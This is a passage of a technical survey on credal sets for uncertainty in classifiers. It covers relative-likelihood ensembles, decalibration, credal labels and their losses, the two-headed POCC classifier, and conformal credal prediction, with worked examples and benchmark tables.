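In 2011, *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*, by Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani, replaced Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with this rule. After five heads in ten tosses, the two give almost the same interval for the probability of heads, 0.41 to 0.59 for the likelihood rule with α = 0.85 and 0.42 to 0.58 for Walley's model with s = 2. After 50 heads in 100, the likelihood interval is 0.47 to 0.53 and Walley's is 0.49 to 0.51. The width of the likelihood interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, as a confidence interval's does, while Walley's shrinks with the number itself. Walley's model therefore has the odd result that counts of 50,003 and 50,000 are enough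 to rule out the second class. The likelihood rule keeps both classes at any ordinary threshold, because equal probabilities have a relative likelihood of 0.99995 given those counts. The two classifiers still performed similarly on three datasets with comparable settings, where both named a single class for about 95% of the inputs and their accuracy on those inputs differed by at most half a percentage point.

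### Training networks to be plausible but different

A computer can easily try every bias of a coin, but not every setting of a network's millions of weights. An ensemble gives a sample of the plausible networks, but ordinary training produces a poor sample because the networks cluster near the best fit. They all start with nearly equal probabilities for all classes, minimise the same loss on the same data, and stop when they can hardly improve. At α = 0.8, a network with four fifths of the best likelihood is also plausible, but nothing in this process would lead to one.

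Löhr and colleagues change both the start and the end of training. They first train one network as well as they can and treat it as the best model. They then start every other network with a probability of almost 1 for one class, whatever the input, by setting one of the constants that the last layer adds to the class scores to 100. With three classes and 20 networks, about seven networks start at each corner of the triangle, so the initial credal set is the whole triangle. In an ordinary ensemble, the set starts as a small cluster around the centre and grows during training.

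Training then raises each member's relative likelihood from near zero until it reaches that member's target. The targets are evenly spaced between α and 1. For α = 0.8, one member stops at about 0.80, the next at 0.81, and so on. A member that stops early should keep some of its initial bias on inputs where the data have done little to correct it. The lowest and highest probabilities that the members assign to a class form the interval for that class.

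The starting constant and the number of networks also affect the result. On pairs of sentences, a constant of 5 gave low coverage, while with a constant of 500 some networks never reached their targets and the sets stayed wide. The trade-off between coverage and efficiency stopped changing at about 20 networks. Löhr and colleagues do not establish how many networks are needed to approximate the full set of plausible models well.

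### Coverage and efficiency on annotators' votes

To measure coverage, Löhr and colleagues use three datasets in which many people labelled each item, and treat the share of votes for each class as its true probability. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. About 51 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. In QualityMRI, radiologists rated the image quality of 310 MRI scans, and the ratings were merged into two classes.

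Each cell below gives coverage first and efficiency second, for ensembles of 20 networks:

| | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10 | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.85, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.26 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 0.56, 0.49 | 0.63, 0.86 | 0.68, 0.36 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.41, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.61, 0.42 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 0.25, 0.76 | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.53 |
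| Credal wrapper | 0.45, 0.61 | 0.45, 0.96 | 0.36, 0.61 |
| Credal ensembling, nothing discarded | 0.30, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.96 | 0.33, 0.61 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.00, 0.98 | 0.09, 1.00 | 0.19, 0.79 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.20, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.18 |

With a suitable α, the new method beats credal Bayesian deep learning on both scores on every dataset. Its main advantage over the credal wrapper is that users can choose how to trade coverage against set size. The wrapper lies on or close to the curve that the new method traces as α changes, so its sets are about as good for their size. But it offers only one point on the curve, always with coverage below one half, while lowering α can bring the new method's coverage to 0.75 or more. On two of the datasets, this makes the sets very large. At α = 0.2, the average interval for a ChaosNLI class is 0.69 wide.

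Wide sets are probably right for QualityMRI, because the best network learned too little from the data to justify narrow intervals. It classified about 60% of the test scans correctly, while always naming the more common class would have been correct for 62%.

At α = 1, only the best model qualifies in theory, so the efficiency should be 1. It was 0.76 on ChaosNLI because the method still trains 20 networks from different corners, and their predictions differ even when all are trained for the best fit. The width of the sets therefore doesn't depend on α alone.

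On CIFAR-10, credal ensembling has a coverage of 0 and the wrapper has 0.45 at the same efficiency, because credal ensembling uses the convex hull and the wrapper uses the interval set. A class that no annotator chose has a vote share of exactly 0, but a network's softmax always gives it slightly more than 0, and so does any average of networks. The convex hull therefore can't contain a vote distribution with such a zero. Strictly, the interval set can't either, so the wrapper's 0.45 presumably depends on rounding.

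The votes are also only a sample. If 100 people vote and the true probability of an answer is 0.5, its share of the votes falls outside 0.4 to 0.6 about one time in 20. A narrow set can therefore contain the true distribution and still miss the votes, so the measured coverage of precise methods is lower than their true coverage. Sampling error can't explain a coverage of 0.001, the unrounded figure for credal deep ensembles on ChaosNLI, but we shouldn't expect even a good narrow set to have a measured coverage near 1.

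### What the threshold guarantees for a large network

For simple models, a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks (1938) converts the relative likelihood threshold α into a confidence level. With many tosses, a coin's interval at α = 0.8 contains the true bias about half the time, and 95% confidence requires an α of about 0.15. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* notes that this conversion requires regularity conditions. Large networks violate the usual ones because many different settings of the weights give identical predictions, and there are often more weights than training examples.

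Memorisation causes a more basic problem. Suppose the candidates for the ten coin tosses also include a model that predicts the exact sequence observed, so its likelihood is 1. The coin with p = 0.6 now has a relative likelihood of 0.0012, and the fair coin has 0.001, so any ordinary threshold excludes both. A large network can come close to memorising its training labels in this way. If the labels are partly random, a strict threshold then excludes the true distribution, because it fits the labels much worse than the network does.

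The experiments seem to avoid this by using a looser threshold than the definition implies. With α = 0.2, a plausible model's total log-likelihood can be at most ln 5, or about 1.6, below the best model's. A network would reach this limit by giving a single training image one fifth of the probability that the best network gives it. Yet at α = 0.2, the weakest member on CIFAR-10 classified only 49% of test images correctly, compared with 93.5% for the best network. Its total log-likelihood over the 50,000 training images must have been far more than 1.6 below the best network's. The results make sense if the threshold applied to the average likelihood per image instead of the product.

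If so, the sets have a different meaning. With a threshold of 0.8 on the average likelihood per toss, the plausible biases run from 0.28 to 0.87 after both six heads in ten tosses and 600 heads in 1,000. More data would improve the best estimate without narrowing the interval around it, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. The high coverage in the table still holds for those datasets, but it doesn't follow from Wilks's theorem, and someone with a new dataset would have to choose α by testing.

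### Decalibration: one network and two shifts per class

Training 20 networks takes a lot of compute, and for the largest models it is infeasible. Hofman and colleagues therefore start from a single trained network and distort its predictions until they are barely plausible. They call this *decalibration* because it does the reverse of calibration, which adjusts a network's scores to make its probabilities more accurate.

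Decalibration adds a constant c to each class score z before the softmax, using the same constants for every input:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ + cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ + cₖ).

In practice the method shifts one class at a time, by an amount t, and leaves the other scores alone. If the class had probability p before the shift, it now has

p eᵗ / (1 − p + p eᵗ).

A positive t raises the likelihood of the training examples that belong to the class and lowers that of the others. The method increases t from zero until the relative likelihood of the shifted network falls to α, then decreases t from zero until the same happens. These two shifts give the upper and lower probability of the class for any new input. With the ten coin tosses and α = 0.8, the score for heads can move down by 0.43 or up by 0.44, which gives the same interval as before, 0.49 to 0.70.

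These limits are easy to find because of the log-likelihood's shape. Its slope at a shift t equals the number of training examples in the class minus the sum of the probabilities that the shifted network gives the class over all training examples. That sum grows with t, so the slope falls. The log-likelihood therefore has a single peak and falls away on both sides, as long as the training data contain the class and at least one other. The acceptable shifts form a single interval, and each end can be found by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The probability of the class rises with t, so its bounds are at the two ends. CIFAR-10 needs 20 searches, two for each class, and the results apply to every new image.

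Shifting all the scores at once would explore more alternatives than shifting one. If the training data contain many animals that could be either a cat or a dog, raising only the score for "dog" may make "cat" less probable with the least loss of fit. The one-class method can't do this, because lowering the score for "cat" raises the probability of every other class in the same proportion. Its intervals can therefore be narrower than those from the full set of acceptable shifts.

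When all the scores can move, the upper probability is still manageable to compute. The acceptable combinations of shifts form a convex region, and the logarithm of a class's probability is a concave function on it, so a search that keeps moving toward higher values will reach the maximum. The lower probability requires the minimum, which is somewhere on the region's boundary. A search toward lower values can stop at a point that is lower than its surroundings but higher than some distant part of the boundary, and with many classes the boundary is too large to check. Hofman and colleagues leave this general problem open.

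The comparison of decalibration with the ensembles used the same three annotated datasets. On CIFAR-10, decalibration gave better combinations of coverage and efficiency than relative-likelihood ensembles at high coverage, and similar ones at medium coverage. It was also better on QualityMRI. On ChaosNLI it could reach both high and low coverage, matching the relative-likelihood ensembles at the high end and credal ensembling at the low end.

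On CIFAR-10, training took 2,136 seconds with decalibration, 12,676 with a relative-likelihood ensemble of ten networks, and 21,363 with an ordinary ensemble of ten. The relative-likelihood ensemble takes less time than the ordinary one because its members stop training early. Nearly all of decalibration's time must go into training its one network, which any classifier needs anyway.

### Models that nobody can retrain

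Decalibration needs only a model's scores and some labelled examples, so it works on models that someone else has trained. One of these is TabPFN, a network for tabular data trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. It takes a task's training examples as part of its input and predicts without changing its weights, so an ensemble method has nothing to retrain.

Tabular datasets rarely have many human labels per row, so Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest on each dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as the true ones, and drew new labels from them for TabPFN to learn from. The credal sets were small and often contained the forest's distribution. This test is cleaner than one based on human labels, because the new labels come from the distribution that the set should contain. But the forest's trees were shallow, which may make its probabilities easier to learn than real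 ones.

They also used the sets to decide which examples to label next. TabPFN started with two examples per class on average and repeatedly received the same number of new ones, chosen for their epistemic uncertainty. Accuracy rose faster than with randomly chosen examples. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and a comparison with choosing examples by the uncertainty in TabPFN's ordinary predictions would have shown whether the credal sets were responsible for the improvement.

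CLIP, the other main example, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". Its original training data are not available, so Hofman and colleagues computed the likelihood on the CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting sets had high coverage and high efficiency on the test images. CLIP misclassified a ship in a dry dock, and the intervals for that image were highest for ship, truck and car.

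Here the threshold keeps predictions in the credal set if they fit the labels nearly as well as CLIP's own, which is a weaker standard than fitting nearly as well as the best. CLIP classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, fewer than a small network trained on the dataset, so it is not the best-fitting model for those labels, and some shifts may even improve its fit. The method also needs labelled images for the task, whereas CLIP's appeal is that it can classify without them.

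The choice of words is another source of uncertainty. With labels in Swahili, CLIP's accuracy fell to 9%, about the level of guessing, and in the example Hofman and colleagues show, the intervals were wide for every class. Swahili uses the same word for "bird" and "airplane", so the labels themselves were part of the problem. The method cannot represent uncertainty about which labels or phrases to use.

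### What a few score shifts can miss

The shifted probability depends only on the shift t and the original probability p. For a given class, t is the same for every input, so the width of an input's interval depends only on p and not on how many similar inputs the training data contain. If the score can move by 0.5 in either direction, a probability of 0.5 becomes an interval from 0.38 to 0.62, and a probability of 0.99 becomes an interval from 0.984 to 0.994.

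Decalibration therefore can't distinguish the tossed coin from the untossed one if the network gives both a probability of 0.5. It widens the interval equally for an image that people find ambiguous and for an image unlike anything in the training data. It still achieves good coverage on annotated datasets because the test inputs there resemble the training inputs. On such inputs, moderate probabilities often mean that people disagree, so wider intervals around them are useful.

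Confident mistakes are the most worrying case. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, misclassified a photograph of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with high confidence and narrow intervals. Ordinary CLIP, which is less accurate on skin images overall, classified the melanoma correctly and with wider intervals. One photograph doesn't establish how often this happens, but under the formula, small shifts always leave a very confident prediction almost unchanged.

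Relative-likelihood ensembles can do better in principle, because their members may disagree about an unfamiliar input even when each is confident. But in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, the sets from both methods grew only slightly as corrupting blood-cell images reduced accuracy. The paper attributes this to the width of the sets depending more on how the models were trained than on the input. It proposes a local version that measures likelihood on the training examples most similar to the new input.

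## Training on labels that are themselves sets of probabilities

The credal sets so far express doubt about the model or about a small dataset. The training labels can be doubtful too. Suppose ten people look at a blurry photograph, and seven of them see a cat, two a dog and one a fox. Their votes can become a training label in at least three ways:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
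| Soft label | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Credal label | at least 0.7 | at most 0.3 | at most 0.3 |

The majority label is the same for this photograph as for one that all ten people call a cat. The soft label records the split, but it gives the vote shares as exact probabilities, although another ten people might have voted differently. A *credal label* is a set of admissible distributions, in this case all those that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. On the triangle, these distributions fill the smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3), which contains both the majority label and the soft label.

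Such labels can also come from sources other than votes. If an annotator can only rule out a fox, they can answer "cat or dog", and the label is the set of all distributions that give "fox" zero probability. If nobody has looked at a photograph, its label is the set of all distributions over the three classes.

### The best case and the worst case

A network normally learns by comparing its prediction with one target. One measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the target's own entropy, so it is zero when the prediction equals the target. A credal label offers infinitely many targets. The *optimistic loss* uses the target in the set that is closest to the prediction, and the *pessimistic loss* uses the one that is furthest away:

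optimistic loss = minimum over q in the set of KL(q, prediction)
pessimistic loss = maximum over q in the set of KL(q, prediction).

Here are the losses for two predictions about the photograph:

| Prediction | Majority label | Soft label | Credal label, optimistic | Credal label, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.44 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

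The prediction that gives "cat" 0.8 lies inside the credal label, so its optimistic loss is zero. Its loss is highest against the target (0.7, 0, 0.3), because the prediction gives "fox" only 0.05.

The optimistic loss goes back to Hüllermeier's *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (2013), which describes it as a way to disambiguate data. Minimising the total loss finds the model and the most plausible precise label for each imprecise one together. If a photograph labelled "cat or dog" resembles many photographs labelled "cat", treating it as a cat gives the lowest total loss. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) studies the same loss under another name and assumes that the label set always contains the true label.

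The optimistic loss works only if the rest of the data can show which label is correct. If every photograph of a certain kind is labeled "cat or dog", calling them all cats gives zero loss, and so does calling them all dogs. The reason for the imprecision also matters, as it does with missing feature values. If annotators write "cat or dog" only for dogs that look like cats, the optimistic loss will lead the model to classify those dogs as cats. *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data* (2023) points out that any analysis of learning from such labels needs assumptions about how precise labels become imprecise.

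The pessimistic loss scores each prediction against the worst target in the label's set, so it doesn't require a guess about which target is right. Its drawback is that it treats missing information as a reason for caution about every class. For the photograph that nobody has looked at, the optimistic loss is zero whatever the network predicts, while the pessimistic loss pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes, which no evidence supports. The pessimistic loss also grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class that the label still admits approaches zero, so a network would incur a large loss for correctly giving "fox" a probability near zero.

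### Learning from sets but predicting one distribution

Label relaxation applies the optimistic loss to ordinary labels. It was proposed as an alternative to *label smoothing*, a common way to reduce overconfidence that moves a little probability from the observed class to all classes equally. With three classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the label "cat" becomes roughly (0.93, 0.03, 0.03). A network that gives an obvious cat 0.99 is then penalized for exceeding 0.93. In *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021) object that the smoothed target is arbitrary and unlikely to match the true distribution. They replace it with the set of all distributions that give the observed class at least 1 − α. Any prediction inside the set has zero loss, so extreme predictions are neither penalized nor rewarded over others in the set. In their experiments on images, accuracy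 was competitive with label smoothing and calibration was better, often surpassing even methods that need extra data for calibration.

If the prediction is outside the set, the closest target gives the observed class exactly 1 − α and divides the remaining α among the other classes in the proportions the network predicts. With a minimum of 0.7 for "cat" and a prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, the target is (0.7, 0.225, 0.075). The label therefore does not influence whether the network assigns a higher probability to dog or fox.

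*Credal self-supervised learning* uses the same sets for unlabelled images. The usual approach, *pseudo-labelling*, trains the network on labels it predicts itself, which risks reinforcing its mistakes. FixMatch, a well-known method, reduces this risk with a threshold. The network predicts the class of a slightly altered copy of the image, and if the top probability is high enough, that class becomes the label for a heavily altered copy. Images below the threshold contribute nothing to training.

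In *Credal Self-Supervised Learning*, Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021) drop the threshold and turn the network's prediction into a credal label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.4, the label is the set of all distributions that give "cat" at least 0.4, after an adjustment for classes that the network has predicted too often or too rarely. A bound this low constrains the network only weakly, so training can use even very uncertain images from the start. The sets shrink as the network becomes more confident.

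These are the percentages of test images that each method got wrong, averaged over five runs (SVHN is a dataset of house numbers):

| | FixMatch | Credal labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 labelled images | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 labelled images | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled images | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 labelled images | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labelled images | 23.2 | 23.3 |
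| SVHN, 40 labelled images | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labelled images | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The gain is large when labels are very scarce and mostly disappears otherwise. Not all of it comes from the sets. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FixMatch with a similar adjustment for class frequencies achieved three quarters of the improvement, with an error of 7.7%. Replacing the credal labels with smoothed ones gave an error of 8.4%. The advantage in calibration is clearer on SVHN with 40 labels, where the calibration error was 0.022 with credal labels and 0.086 with smoothed ones, though results varied a lot between runs.

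Later work uses credal labels for training data in which some labels are wrong. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) keeps the given label but adds other plausible classes to the set. *SSP-RACL* (2024), which classifies photographs of the retina, counts a class as fully plausible if it is the given label or if the network's probability for it exceeds a threshold. It allows the remaining classes a small probability that depends on each class's error rate. Suppose an image is labeled "dog" but the network is fairly sure it shows a cat. The credal label then admits any split of probability between the two, so training does not penalize the network for predicting "cat". This helps if the label is wrong, but if the network is wrong, the label can no longer correct it.

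Credal pseudo-labels have a related weakness. They come from the network's own probabilities, and nothing ensures that they contain the true distribution. *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) criticises the 2021 method for this and instead builds the sets with conformal prediction, which provides guarantees.

All these networks learn from sets but predict a single distribution. Someone who uses them can't see whether the labels were precise.

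### A classifier with two heads

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, September 2026) introduced the *pessimistic-optimistic credal classifier*, or POCC, which carries the imprecision through to the prediction. Kaizheng Wang also worked on the credal wrapper and CreDRO. POCC is one network with two final layers, or heads, that each predict an ordinary distribution. One head is trained to minimise the pessimistic loss and the other the optimistic loss. Both use the same features, so the second head adds little computation.

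To get a credal label from votes, Wang and Chau keep the share α of the most popular class as a minimum and leave the rest open, as in "cat has at least 0.7". Every distribution in this set consists of a fixed 0.7 for "cat" plus 0.3 to distribute freely, which can also go to "cat". POCC uses the cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence. For a given prediction, the cross-entropy is a weighted average of the losses for the individual classes, so its extremes come from putting all the free probability on one class:

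pessimistic target: 0.7 on "cat" plus 0.3 on the class that the pessimistic head finds least probable
optimistic target: 0.7 on "cat" plus 0.3 on the class that the optimistic head finds most probable.

Suppose the pessimistic head predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the optimistic head (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The pessimistic target is then (0.7, 0, 0.3), with a cross-entropy of 1.05, and the optimistic target is (1, 0, 0), with a cross-entropy of 0.22. Finding the targets takes one pass through the classes, so the training loop needs no search.

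The predicted credal set is the convex hull of the two predictions, which is the line segment between them. If a user needs one distribution, POCC takes the midpoint, here (0.7, 0.225, 0.075). Its uncertainty score is the total variation distance between the heads, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.15 − 0.3| + |0.05 − 0.1|) = 0.2.

This is also the largest amount by which the heads disagree about any class or group of classes.

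It is worth following the training to its end. If the network could fit this photograph perfectly, the optimistic head would reach (1, 0, 0), since its target stays there once "cat" leads. The pessimistic target keeps switching between "dog" and "fox", whichever is lower, until the head settles at (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). So the optimistic head ends up at the majority label and the pessimistic head at a smoothed label. (The optimistic loss of Lienen and Hüllermeier would have stopped at any prediction inside the set. The cross-entropy has no such flat region, because it also rewards targets with low entropy.)

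The final segment runs from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), and its length by this measure is 0.3, the share of voters who did not say "cat". It doesn't contain the soft label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), because "dog" and "fox" have equal probability everywhere on it. The credal label left the remaining 0.3 open, so it doesn't record that more voters chose "dog" than "fox".

A low α can also cause the optimistic head to get stuck. If four of ten people say "cat" and three each say "dog" and "fox", the label requires only that "cat" have a probability of at least 0.4. If the optimistic head initially favours "dog", its target is (0.4, 0.6, 0) for cat, dog and fox. It can then keep giving "dog" a higher probability than "cat", even though fewer people chose "dog".

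The uncertainty score may not measure epistemic uncertainty. POCC gives the same credal label to seven votes out of ten for "cat" as to 700 out of 1,000, although the larger vote leaves little doubt about the distribution. Walley's model with s = 2 would give "cat" an interval of 0.58 to 0.75 for the ten votes and 0.699 to 0.701 for the thousand. POCC's labels are wide where annotators disagree, however many annotators there are. Under most definitions in this field, the uncertainty in a well-measured 70-30 split is aleatoric. Wang and Chau define their uncertainty as doubt about which label distribution the annotations warrant. That definition fits an annotator who states "at least 70%" and means it, but fits labels made from vote counts much less well.

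### The risk bound and its assumption

Wang and Chau prove a bound on the expected cross-entropy of the midpoint prediction on new data. With high probability, it exceeds that of the best ordinary predictor with the same architecture by at most the sum of four terms. One grows with the flexibility of the model class, one shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, and one measures how far training stopped from the optimum. The last is a penalty for imprecise labels. If the class scores lie between −A and A, this penalty is

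2A × average of (1 − α).

It shrinks with more precise labels but not with more data. It can also be large. With A = 10 and an average top vote share of 0.95, it is 1, while assigning equal probability to each of ten classes gives a total cross-entropy of only 2.3. So the bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting its size.

The proof assumes that every credal label contains the true distribution, meaning that the true probability of the top class is at least α. Labels from votes often violate this assumption because a vote share is about as likely to be too high as too low. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.7, eight or more of ten people will say "cat" 38% of the time, and the label will exclude the true distribution. Adding annotators doesn't solve the problem. With 50 annotators and a true probability of 0.95, the vote share is too high 54% of the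 time. Wang and Chau acknowledge that the condition may fail for finite votes. Subtracting a margin from α would make the labels more reliable but increase the penalty.

The bound covers only the midpoint. It doesn't establish how often the predicted segment contains the true distribution, which Wang and Chau leave to a separate analysis. With three or more classes, a line segment is so thin that it will almost never contain the true distribution. The interval set around the two heads would be more likely to contain it. In the cat example, however, that set would still limit the probability of "dog" to 0.15, although a fifth of the voters chose that label.

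The bound belongs to *credal learning theory*. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) start from several training sets, each with its own distribution, such as data from different hospitals. They build a credal set from these and assume that it contains the distribution of the data the model will be used on. One construction fits a distribution to each training set, allows a small fraction of it to be replaced by any other distribution, and takes the convex hull of the results. They derive bounds on the model's error that include the classical ones as special cases.

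*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses the diameter of the credal set as the penalty in such a bound. The diameter is the largest total variation distance between any two members of the set. The paper separates the contribution of different inputs from that of different annotators. If only the annotators vary, the diameter equals the highest rate at which any two of them disagree, which can be measured. Two radiologists who disagree on 4% of scans would add 0.04 to the bound.

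The two parts also interact. Suppose the radiologists disagree only about faint lesions, on 40% of them, and faint lesions make up 10% of the scans, which gives the 4%. In a hospital where faint lesions make up 30% of the scans, the same radiologists would disagree on 12%. A modest change in the patients can therefore make disagreement much more common than it was in the training data.

### Results with human votes

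The main test of POCC uses CIFAR-10H, the same human votes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that Löhr and colleagues used to measure coverage. Wang and Chau trained on these images and tested on 10,000 images from the original training set. POCC learned from credal labels and its competitors from the vote shares. The table gives averages over ten runs in per cent:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | Composite score |
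|---|---|---|---|---|
| POCC | 87.0 | 2.9 | 97.1 | 86.0 |
| Evidential network | 85.0 | 9.5 | 96.7 | 33.1 |
| Laplace bridge | 87.0 | 6.6 | 95.9 | 54.8 |
| Decalibration | 84.3 | 1.0 | 94.9 | 35.4 |
| DAPPr | 86.6 | 6.9 | 97.2 | 68.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.6 | 0.9 | 96.6 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble (five networks) | 87.0 | 4.3 | 96.9 | 77.6 |

The Laplace bridge converts an ordinary network's scores into a Dirichlet distribution, and DAPPr trains a network to output one. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network five times with random parts switched off.

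POCC ranks first or second on both accuracy and area under the curve, and it uses roughly the compute of one network, while the ensemble needs five. But it has no clear lead on any single measure. DAPPr has a slightly larger area under the curve, and dropout and decalibration each have about a third of POCC's calibration error.

The lead is in a composite score that Wang and Chau devised. For each run, they rescale accuracy, calibration and the area under the curve so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and then average the three. A difference on one measure therefore counts for more when the methods are close together on that measure. The areas in the table span only 2.3 points and the calibration errors 8.6, so one point of area counts as much as almost four points of calibration error. Adding or removing a weak method would also change the other methods' scores. A user who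 needs reliable probabilities would reasonably prefer dropout here, regardless of the composite score.

There are other reasons to read the comparison cautiously. Wang and Chau ran decalibration with a threshold of 1 because that value had done best in earlier tests of uncertainty, but it should leave the sets close to single points. The Laplace bridge and decalibration both start from an ordinary network, yet their accuracies differ by 2.7 points, so details of the implementation may matter as much as the method. The comparison also omits the simplest competitor, an ordinary network that learns from the vote shares and rejects images for which its top probability is low. This network might rank the images similarly to POCC, because the distance between POCC's heads tends towards the predicted share of dissenting voters.

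Training the competitors on votes instead of majority labels raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.6% for dropout and from 85.9% to 87.0% for the ensemble. But it also raised the ensemble's calibration error from 1.9%, which is lower than POCC's, to 4.3%.

Wang and Chau repeated the test on MiceBone, which contains scans of collagen fibres labelled by four annotators, and on TreeVersity, which contains plant photographs with at least three votes each. POCC again had the highest composite score on both datasets. Its accuracy was 89.1% on MiceBone and 86.2% on TreeVersity. On TreeVersity, decalibration had slightly better accuracy (86.9%) and calibration. The deep ensemble of five networks reached only 75.7% on TreeVersity, while a single network reached 86.9%, which suggests a problem with how the ensemble was set up.

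Wang and Chau also measured the rank correlation between each uncertainty score and the size of the error on individual images. The evidential network had a higher correlation than POCC on all three datasets, narrowly on CIFAR-10H and by 0.96 to 0.82 on MiceBone. They warn that an inaccurate model can have a misleadingly high correlation, but on MiceBone the evidential network was nearly as accurate as POCC.

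None of these tests could compare the predicted segments with the true label distributions, because the CIFAR-10 images used for testing have only one label each.

### Teacher predictions and smoothed labels

Imprecise labels can also come from another network, as in *knowledge distillation*, where a student network learns from the predicted probabilities of a trained teacher. Wang and Chau softened these probabilities, as is common, by dividing the teacher's scores by 2.5 before the softmax. With each of the three teachers they tried, POCC was more accurate and better calibrated than every competing method on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With one teacher on CIFAR-100, POCC had an accuracy of 77.2% and an area under the curve of 90.6%, compared with 72.7% and 86.5% for the ensemble.

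For label smoothing, they turned each smoothed label into a credal label. The set then has the same size for every image, so it carries no information about which images are ambiguous, and Wang and Chau describe the test as a proxy. The calibration errors on CIFAR-10, in per cent, show a pattern across both experiments. The single network is the one from which decalibration starts:

| Training labels | Single network | Deep ensemble | POCC |
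|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, softened | 8.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Teacher, not softened | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Smoothing of 0.05 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Smoothing of 0.10 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| Smoothing of 0.15 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 6.0 |
| Smoothing of 0.20 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 7.6 |

Softening the labels makes a network underconfident, and more softening makes its calibration worse. With smoothed labels, POCC's calibration error is about half that of the single network. This would follow if one head learns the smoothed label and the other learns the original hard label. Their midpoint would then undo half of the softening, which helps when the labels were softened too much. With the teacher's original probabilities, there is no softening to undo, and both the ensemble and the single network are better calibrated than POCC.

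The accuracy gains remain without softening, so they need another explanation. With the same teacher's original probabilities, POCC reached 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.2% for the ensemble and 77.3% for the Laplace bridge.

POCC had the highest composite score in seven of the eight label-smoothing settings, and came second to the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing of 0.1. But the ensemble had a larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve than POCC in all eight, and was about one point more accurate in every CIFAR-100 setting. On CIFAR-10 with a smoothing of 0.1 or more, even dropout had a larger area than POCC. So when the labels contained no real information about ambiguity, the distance between the heads was a worse guide to errors than the disagreement among separately trained networks.

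## Conformal calibration: credal sets with a coverage guarantee

The credal sets based on relative likelihood often contained the true distribution in tests, but nothing guarantees that they will on a new dataset. *Conformal prediction* offers such a guarantee for almost any classifier. It measures how wrong the classifier is on examples it didn't train on, then makes the predicted sets large enough to allow for errors of that size.

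Conformal prediction usually produces sets of labels. Each held-out example gets a score for how badly the classifier did on it, such as one minus the probability of the correct label. To make the sets contain the correct label 90% of the time, we set a threshold that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. The 90% guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but a bad classifier's scores are high, so the sets are large.

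### From labels to distributions

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, apply the same idea to whole distributions. The held-out examples, called calibration examples, now need known label distributions, such as the vote shares of many annotators. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict a distribution for each input.
2. For each of the n calibration examples, measure the distance between the predicted and the known distribution.
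3. Sort these distances and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the user accepts.
4. For a new input, return every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

Suppose there are nine calibration photographs, and the distance is the total variation distance. For one photograph, the network predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, and the votes are (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), so the distance is 0.10. The nine distances in order are

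0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.35.

For an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.20. If the network predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a new photograph, the credal set consists of all distributions within 0.20 of this prediction. These distributions give "cat" between 0.4 and 0.8, "dog" between 0.1 and 0.5, and "fox" between 0 and 0.3.

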